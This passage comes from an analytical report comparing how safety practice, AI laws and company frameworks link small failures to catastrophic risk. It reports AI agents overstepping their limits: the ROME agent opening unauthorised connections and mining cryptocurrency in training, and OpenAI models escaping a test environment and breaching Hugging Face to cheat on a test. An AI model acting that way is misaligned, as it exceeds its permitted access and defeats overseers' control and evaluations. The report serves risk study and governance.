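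Weick and Sutcliffe also describe a planned 300-acre burn in New Mexico in May 2000 that escaped, destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage. Four planned burns nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. The crew couldn't put out the inner edge of the fire they had lit, and the burn's leader sent exhausted firefighters home, which left six people on the mountain. A dispatcher then declined to approve a fresh crew. The leader had also rated the burn's complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that someone had posted online by mistake. On the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5, the burn would have been rated too complex for the leader's qualifications.

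These accounts work backwards from disasters, so they include the broken alarms at Bhopal but not those at plants where nothing happened. To judge how much warning a small failure gives, we also need to know how often the same failure occurs and no disaster follows. The purchasing agent gets stuck in a loop in nine years out of ten, so a company that treated every loop as a sign of a takeover would nearly always be wrong.

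### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA engineers came to tolerate a warning sign. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they worked out the cause and made a repair each time. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. In her 1996 book, Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance", meaning that departures from a standard gradually become part of how an organisation works.

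NASA repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Weick and Sutcliffe report that NASA's managers had considered the strike "almost in-family", meaning they thought they largely understood it.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the shuttle's damaged seals and loose foam looked less alarming before the accidents than they do now. The shuttle was still experimental, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so these were two anomalies among many.

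NASA had plenty of records, which weakens the argument for recording every nuisance as a possible warning. The engineers responded to the problems, and their apparent success reassured them. This differs somewhat from alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding.

A better test is whether the design allowed for the failure. NASA's engineers hadn't expected the O-rings to erode, so a safe return with eroded O-rings showed only that the erosion hadn't yet gone far enough to cause an accident. The purchasing company could apply the same test. If it expects occasional loops and has set the agent to stop after 20 attempts, a loop that stops at 20 is normal, but one that reaches 5,000 means the limit has failed, even if the extra queries cost only $3.

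### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* summarises the book's ratio as 300 accidents with no injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one with a major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

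*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that European accident statistics do have roughly this shape, but the shape alone doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose a factory has 300 slips for every death, and all the deaths come from gas explosions. Non-slip shoes might halve the number of slips, lowering the ratio to 150 to 1, without preventing any deaths.

The safety specialist Manuele calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries equally. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* supports Manuele's view. It compares 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and finds that the fatal ones differed from the others in both type and contributing factors. However, 20 deaths are a small sample, and because the other 79 accidents were also serious, the study can't show how deaths compare with bruises and near misses.

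Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* used a much larger set of records, from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, to test whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death, before and after adjusting for the mine's working hours and other incidents.

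| Incident in the previous year | By itself | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before the adjustments, every kind of incident predicted deaths, probably in large part because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. After the adjustments, the two kinds of lesser injury no longer helped to predict deaths, but events that injured nobody still did. Each extra event of this kind raised the odds of a death by about 2%, so ten would raise them by about 22% when compounded.

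The reporting rules probably explain why an event with no injury is, surprisingly, a better predictor than an injury. Mines must report gas explosions, roof falls, hoist failures and fires that last more than 30 minutes, even when nobody is hurt. A roof fall that misses everyone could easily have killed someone, while many minor injuries could not have been much worse. Yorio and Moore didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results better than the idea that all small accidents are warnings.

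Yorio and Moore interpret their results as partial support for Heinrich, because more incidents of lower severity were associated with more deaths later. They also note that some earlier studies found that minor and severe accidents share causes, while others found that they don't. Both findings could be right, because the answer may depend on which small accidents a study includes.

### The Texas City explosion

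The explosion on 23 March 2005 at BP's largest oil refinery, in Texas City, Texas, shows what can happen when managers track the wrong small accidents. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the explosion in detail.

That morning, workers restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol, after a month of maintenance. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. Operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, because one of them had closed the outlet valve, contrary to the startup procedure.

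The tower's gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP hadn't assigned the additional control room operator that an earlier staffing review had recommended for startups.

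Liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower and ran down to three relief valves, which opened for six minutes under the pressure. They discharged into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The system dated from the 1950s and had no flare, which a modern system would have used to burn the escaping gas safely. The drum filled up, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud. The engine of a pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud.

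The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the drum. It also injured 180 other people, forced 43,000 to stay indoors, and caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses.

There had been many relevant warnings. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Three of these were never entered in any BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look for it in the computer records. As with the O-rings, people had come to treat a deviation as normal because it hadn't yet led to disaster.

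Managers were instead watching the personal injury rate, which was very low. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever". BP's senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. Some workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe. According to the refinery's own plan for 2005, the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

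The CSB recommended that BP commission an independent review of safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety involves leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours. The panel found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". It also found serious process safety problems at all five refineries, though its job was not to determine the cause of the explosion.

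Regulators had a similar blind spot. The CSB found that the national workplace safety agency focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare, catastrophic accidents.

Texas City supports the early-warning argument for some small failures and undermines it for others. Earlier stack releases and tower overfilling were direct warnings, because they involved the same equipment and the same mistakes as the explosion. Trips and cut hands were poor indicators of the risk at the tower. A catalogue that treated all these events as early warnings could have repeated BP's error, since a fall in trips might have hidden a rise in leaks.

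### Counting only failures on the path to a disaster

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, published *Recommended Practice 754*, a guide that separates the two kinds of event. Now in its third edition, it sets out four tiers of process safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. Keim, who described the guide to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board for API, cited the Baker Panel's point that good personal safety statistics do not indicate process safety.

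Tiers 1 and 2 count escapes of material from the equipment meant to hold it, with the more serious escapes in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, and Tier 4 covers operating discipline and how well the management system works. The table applies the tiers to Texas City.

| Tier | What it covers | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes with greater consequences | The explosion itself |
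| 2 | Escapes with lesser consequences | A small release from the stack |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid rising above the gauge's range |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Skipped steps in the startup procedure |

The tiers include the overfilled tower even if it harms nobody and costs nothing, but not a worker who slips in the car park and breaks a leg. The guide therefore includes small events because of where they could lead, not because of the damage they did.

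The guide still depends on the idea behind Heinrich's triangle. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), says that an increase in low-consequence events might mean a worse one is imminent. This is more plausible in API's version because all the events involve the same hazard, the escape of dangerous material. But AIChE gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example for Tier 4, and a manager could easily take that to include not wearing a seat belt. The category is useful only if the company asks which behaviours could contribute to a leak.

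Companies also define their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, according to Keim's slides, while the top two tiers have standard definitions and are suitable for public reporting. A refinery can therefore choose measures that suit its equipment, but outsiders can't easily compare refineries on the small events that might give the earliest warning.

### The ROME agent and the looping query

In at least one recorded case, suspicious activity during an AI's training led to a serious discovery. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the case, which involved an AI agent called ROME. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. ROME could run programs and use software tools in what was supposed to be a closed environment.

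Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money, and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the violations occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

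The paper states that the first warning of the mining came from security monitoring rather than from training measurements, and it describes the team's higher computing costs only as a consequence. ROME is therefore good evidence that wasted computing can have a dangerous cause, but not that a company would discover that cause by monitoring its spending.

The paper gives convincing evidence of what the agent did, but not the number of violations or the amount of computing lost. Its explanation, that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, is much less convincing because no experiment isolates the cause.

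The same paper treats ordinary loops differently, as a quality problem. When the team collected training examples, it checked them for infinite loops and redundant operations. If an agent got stuck or crashed, the software confined the failure to that agent's closed environment. Such loops are close to the problem in IBM's entry on redundant actions, and the team had no apparent reason to connect them with the security violations.

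A looping query and an intruder might leave the purchasing company with the same bill, so it would need other observations to tell them apart.

| What to check | Suggests a harmless loop | Suggests a dangerous cause |
|---|---|---|
| Where the traffic goes | The usual price database | An address nobody approved |
| What the computing does | Repeats the same request | Runs programs unrelated to purchasing |
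| Which systems the agent tries to use | Only those it may use | Others, perhaps with a password it found |
| What happens at the retry limit | The agent stops | The activity continues or moves elsewhere |
| Whether the logs explain the bill | Fully | Only in part |

Some observations are far more informative than a high bill. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is doing something unauthorised in a given month. Half of those agents have unusually high bills, as do 5% of the others. A high bill then raises the chance of unauthorised activity from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that half of the agents doing something unauthorised contact an unapproved address, but only one in 1,000 of the others does. Contact with such an address raises the chance to about 1 in 21. If the two signs are independent within each group, an agent with both has a 1 in 3 chance of doing something unauthorised.

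These invented figures illustrate a sensible use for the bill. Alone, the bill is too weak a sign to justify shutting the agent down, but it could prompt a quick check of where the traffic is going, which would show whether to call the security team. The check isn't conclusive, because a routine software update may contact a new address, and an intruder could do all its damage through systems the agent already has permission to use.

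### Harm that accumulates

Small failures could also matter if enough of them added up, even without revealing or triggering anything. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes this kind of case about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive one, the catastrophe is abrupt, for instance because a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. In the accumulative one, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

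To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into important networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars.

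One objection is that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered.

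Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, because it makes the model more realistic and shows where monitoring is needed, and suggests testing the idea with computer simulations. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds are, and without them a regulator couldn't use the model to tell whether the system could tolerate another disruption.

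The larger difficulty for a catalogue that includes operational nuisances is that the "small" disruptions in this scenario are enormous. Losing 40% of jobs would be a historic disaster even if nothing followed, and a blackout across three continents would by itself exceed most legal thresholds for catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also says that not all social risks have existential implications. The hypothesis is a reason to consider manipulation, surveillance and unemployment together with extinction, but it doesn't automatically extend to a few hundred dollars of wasted computing.

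Whether nuisances can accumulate into a large failure depends on whether their effects last. Looping queries could cost many companies a large sum in total, but each company can pay its bill and carry on as before. Suppose a faulty agent sends false emergency warnings, and each one causes 1% of the people who still trust such warnings to stop trusting them. After 100 false warnings, only about 37% of the people who trusted them at first would still do so. Each false warning does little harm, but together they may lead many people to ignore the warning of a real flood.

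Wasted computing has a lasting effect if it uses enough electricity to add to pollution, and Kasirzadeh includes AI's energy use among the social risks. That harm depends on the total energy used by all AI systems, and most of that use has nothing to do with loops. A single entry for total energy use would describe the harm better than a link from every looping query to climate change.

Kasirzadeh makes a stronger argument for a shared catalogue when discussing how governments manage risk. Separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks can leave gaps where problems build up unnoticed. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. People who study different risks would need to exchange information, but they could do so without treating every minor failure as a step towards collapse.

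### Which nuisances deserve a link

The taxonomy should link a nuisance to a severe hazard if someone can describe how either could lead to the other. The description should include a shared cause, a failed safeguard, or lasting damage that makes a later failure worse. "Both involve the same agent" is too vague, as "both are accidents" was at Texas City.

By this rule, the looping query could have a link in some circumstances and none in others.

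| What the company observes | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a price query and stops at its limit | None | The safeguard worked |
| The agent runs far past its limit | Takeover | The company may also be unable to stop an agent that is doing real damage |
| The bill rises and the logs don't explain it | Takeover | An intruder or the agent itself may be using the computing |
| The agent floods staff with requests for approval | Precursor purchase | Tired staff may approve a dangerous order |
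| The agent writes the same report twice | None | Nobody has described a path to severe harm |

Cost is a poor guide to which nuisances need a link. The second case would deserve attention even if the loop cost almost nothing. A loop that cost $5,000 but stopped where it should would be a matter for the budget manager.

Each link between a small failure and a catastrophic risk should also name a check, such as testing whether the company can still shut the agent down. Without a check, the link only adds another alarming phrase to the catalogue. The company can't link every entry, because if most of them carry a takeover warning, staff will learn to treat the warning as normal.

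The company can remove links that turn out to be useless. If it checks 300 unexplained bills and finds a harmless cause every time, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such bills have a dangerous cause. That might justify replacing a day-long investigation with a five-minute look at the traffic, but not ignoring the bills, because a 1 in 100 chance of a takeover is still far too high.

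## How do laws and company frameworks set catastrophic risk apart?

A catalogue that links an agent stuck in a loop to an AI takeover keeps minor and severe risks in one system. Laws on advanced AI and AI companies' safety frameworks mostly separate them. They describe a level of harm, impose special duties for risks that could reach it, and leave the rest to other rules or to the operator.

Most of these regimes combine two thresholds. A harm threshold, such as 50 deaths, determines which disasters a developer has to plan for. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and usually determines when the developer has to act. If the developer's tests show that the model can give that help, safeguards become compulsory before anyone has been hurt.

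### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "systemic risk". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or euros of damage, but the risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the chain of companies that build on the model.

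The looping query fails the first condition, however much it costs, because much weaker models also get stuck in loops. The precursor purchase could meet all three conditions if the agent's model knew enough chemistry to help a weapon-maker and if thousands of other companies used the same model.

The Act presumes a model is advanced enough for these rules if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

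Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. To do this, they list possible dangers to health, safety, security, rights and society, gather evidence from their own and similar models, and consider features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They then decide which dangers are systemic.

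This process could add a fifth risk, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, covers only the same four.

The EU asks providers to plan for very large harms, but also to report incidents much smaller than a catastrophe. A single death counts as a "serious incident" under the Act, as does serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. So does a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code gives providers two days to make a first report about disrupted infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other harms.

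### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a developer's own storage and use of a model as well as its release.

The harm must also come about in one of three ways, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025): the model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The law excludes harm from information that was already public, from lawful federal activity, and from events to which the model didn't materially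 contribute.

SB 53's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also keep the framework up to date and summarise its assessments when it releases a model, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties.

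California also has a lower threshold for some reports. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person is killed or injured, the developer must tell the state's emergency office. It normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version, which set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it aligns some key definitions with California's. These appear to include the definition of catastrophic risk, which would lower New York's threshold to more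 than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version of the act also replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers will have to publish and follow a risk framework. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does.

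In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not change either state's thresholds, because only Congress or a court can override a state statute.

Neither law would require anything of the company with the purchasing agent. The company uses a model that another developer trained, so the duties fall on that developer, even though the company decides whether to screen orders for precursor chemicals.

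### OpenAI

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different harm thresholds. One, the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the gravest risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that it handles many lesser harms elsewhere.

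A capability must create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category":

- someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would reach the severe level
- existing tools, such as those available in 2021, couldn't produce the same outcome
- people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

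The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The precursor purchase is close to the first category because one of OpenAI's biological tests checks whether a model can use tools to order precursor materials over the internet.

The second criterion could exclude a grave risk because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate group of "Research Categories" partly for this reason. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there in 2025, although it considers nuclear risks likely to be far more severe, because it can't fully study them without classified information.

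Under OpenAI's written rules, a model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release. One with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

OpenAI used the Critical level for the first time in 2026. In August, when it thought its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

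OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's most capable training runs must now use a form of monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing they need. The extra computing is used for a safeguard, though an engineer who saw only the computing bill might mistake it for waste.

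The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how the company meets legal requirements, has a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the voluntary framework's death threshold is about 40 times higher. The newer threshold differs slightly from the one in California's law, which also counts serious injuries. An accident with ten deaths and 60 serious injuries would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI describes its figure as an example of severe harm and doesn't rule out others.

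Under this second framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework sorts capabilities into three tiers for most risks, but it doesn't yet define tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, OpenAI included a similar risk in the second framework because the EU's Code includes it.

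### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic doesn't use a number at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, applies to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves California's figures to separate compliance documents. The policy has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
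- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, which could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research in key fields, starting with AI itself.

Unlike OpenAI's frameworks, this list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

The duties have changed since 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and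 to explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It still plans specific protections at each threshold, but no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the reports and thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

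Anthropic has reached the last of its four thresholds. The company counts it as met if AI is likely to be doubling the pace of AI progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from 10 November stating that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document published the day before, its newest released model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the first is a forecast about the company's research and the second is an assessment of a single model. The plans for this threshold include far stronger security, a log of all critical AI development work, and outside review of the risk reports.

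The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers fields where the company thinks future models could do severe harm. It defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and takes a more tentative approach to models that might resist human control. The company added manipulation about five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind must document an argument that the risks are acceptable. It must also protect the model more strongly against theft. The framework doesn't define "severe" by a number of deaths or dollars.

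### The thresholds side by side

| Regime | Deaths | Dollars | Must it be a single event? | Who is covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the risk |
| EU, serious incident | One | "Serious" property damage, no figure | Yes, one incident or malfunction | The same providers | Report it |
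| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Mainly large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Apparently the same as California | Apparently the same as California | Apparently yes | Mainly large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a framework |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | No | OpenAI | Put safeguards in place before release, or during development |
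| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion | Yes | OpenAI | Don't deploy unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No figure | No figure | No | Anthropic | Publish risk reports and maintain protections |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No figure | No figure | No | Google DeepMind | Show that the risk is acceptable before release |

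### An outage and 5,000 thefts

Suppose the purchasing agent uses the password it found to enter a regional electricity company's control system, and the power fails for two days. Twenty people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and property damage totals $800 million.

The outage is not a catastrophe under California's definition because it reaches only about 40% of the threshold for people and 80% of the threshold for money. The law treats deaths and damage as alternatives, so an event has to meet one threshold in full. A law that added the two percentages would count the outage as a catastrophe, because they total about 120%.

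If another 31 people had serious injuries, the total would be 51 and the outage would qualify. The classification could then depend on whether a doctor described one patient's hypothermia as serious.

The model's developer would probably still have to report the 20 deaths to California as a loss of control. In the EU they would be a serious incident, and the developer would have ten days to make a first report. (The two-day limit might not apply, since the power came back and the disruption was arguably not irreversible.)

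The outage is about a hundred times too small to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's voluntary framework. It could still lead OpenAI to reassess the model, because a model that broke into a well-protected control system by itself might have a High or Critical cyber capability. Using a password from an email would be much weaker evidence of such a capability.

The cause can matter more than the damage. Suppose the power had failed because a model misread 2.5 gigawatts as 25, as in the earlier decimal comma example. No weapon, crime or escape from control would be involved, so the event wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under California's law even if it killed 1,000 people. The EU's definition doesn't require a particular kind of conduct, but the provider would have to decide whether the fault was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since older software can also misread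 a comma.

If copies of the agent at 5,000 companies each tricked suppliers into paying $300,000 in false refunds over a year, the total would be $1.5 billion. California's law covers theft committed without human oversight, but if each copy's thefts count as a separate incident, none comes near the $1 billion threshold. A prosecutor might argue that the thefts were a single incident because one faulty model caused them all, while the developer would say there were 5,000 separate incidents.

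OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't require a single event, but $1.5 billion is far too little to qualify as severe harm, and suppliers could recover at least some of their money. The EU's definition fits best because it includes harm that spreads through the many companies using a model. Even under that definition, the provider would have to identify large-scale theft as a systemic risk, since it isn't one of the four that the Code specifies.

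### Harms that fall between regimes

The outage and the thefts support an objection to separating nuisances from catastrophic risks, because they show that a harm can be too large for one company to treat as a nuisance but too small, slow or ordinary for the rules on catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which many disruptions gradually weaken society, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that California's definition leaves out whole subjects, including environmental damage, disinformation, and AI that perpetuates racism or sexism. They also point out that the law doesn't cover systems that governments use to score people or accuse them of fraud.

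Defenders of separation can reply that other laws cover these harms. The families of the 20 people could sue, the electricity company has its own regulator, and theft is already a crime. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which concern matters such as bias and discrimination. So legislators had not ignored lesser harms, and a catastrophe law that also covered hiring, pollution and fraud might address none of these risks well.

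The reply is convincing about discrimination, at least where states enforce their laws, but less so about the outage. Lawsuits compensate for deaths only after they happen, and a power regulator can inspect the electricity company but not the developer of an AI agent that someone outside the company was using. Perhaps no one had a duty, before the outage, to test whether that agent would use a stolen password. A safeguard against larger cyberattacks might still have prevented the outage. Work on catastrophic risks is less likely to catch the misread comma, because a team looking for weapons and escapes has no reason to test decimal commas.

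### Arguments at the boundary

A company near a threshold has a reason to argue that it falls on the side with fewer requirements. Nobody can count the "more than 50 people" before an event, so the developer has to judge whether a risk of that size is "foreseeable and material". California's law gives no probability for either word. Two honest teams could agree that an attack has a one in 100,000 chance of killing 60 people and still disagree about whether it counts as a catastrophic risk.

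Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold. If prices rise by 3% a year, the same $800 million outage would cost just over $1 billion after eight years and would legally count as a catastrophe, even though the physical damage hadn't changed.

Removing the numbers wouldn't end these arguments. An outsider would find it hard to show that Anthropic has misjudged what counts as "fundamental destabilization", but anyone can check whether an accident hurt 51 people. Numbers are therefore more useful for judging an event afterwards than for deciding whether to prepare for one.

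Developers can reduce the problem by resolving doubts in favour of caution. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model was. This helps with measuring capabilities, but the company still makes the judgement itself, and the extra safeguards may delay a profitable release.

### Imagined disasters and present injuries

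In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the choice of risks itself. They argue that descriptions of AI risk look objective but result from human choices about "what to name, measure, and address". Companies present risk as something inside the model, so responsibility goes to the companies and their technical experts. Questions about people's rights and who should answer for harm already happening get less attention.

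The frameworks support the first part of this argument. In 2025 OpenAI decided that persuasion wasn't severe enough to track, while Google DeepMind decided that harmful manipulation was. Neither decision followed from a measurement alone. The large gap between OpenAI's two harm thresholds was also a choice, since one reflects what the company considers most important and the other the law.

Domino and Weedon are also right that a capability test leaves out much of what determines harm. A test showing that a model can order precursor chemicals doesn't show whether the purchasing company checks its customers, or who would compensate the victims if it didn't.

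Their main example gives less support to the claim that these disasters are imaginary. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material for cheating on a test. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. These breaches were real, and they make larger ones easier to believe, though they did far less damage than any catastrophe threshold requires. Domino and Weedon use the OpenAI case mainly to argue that coverage of "rogue" AI overlooked the people who had designed and configured the experiment, which can also be true.

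The headline experiments described earlier found little sign that attention to catastrophe takes the public's attention from present injuries, but they didn't test legislators or company budgets. Companies also have other policies for lesser harms. OpenAI still restricts political manipulation through its usage rules, and Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. But risks outside the main framework lack one safeguard, because a usage rule doesn't block a model's release as a Critical rating can.

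### Separate owners and budgets

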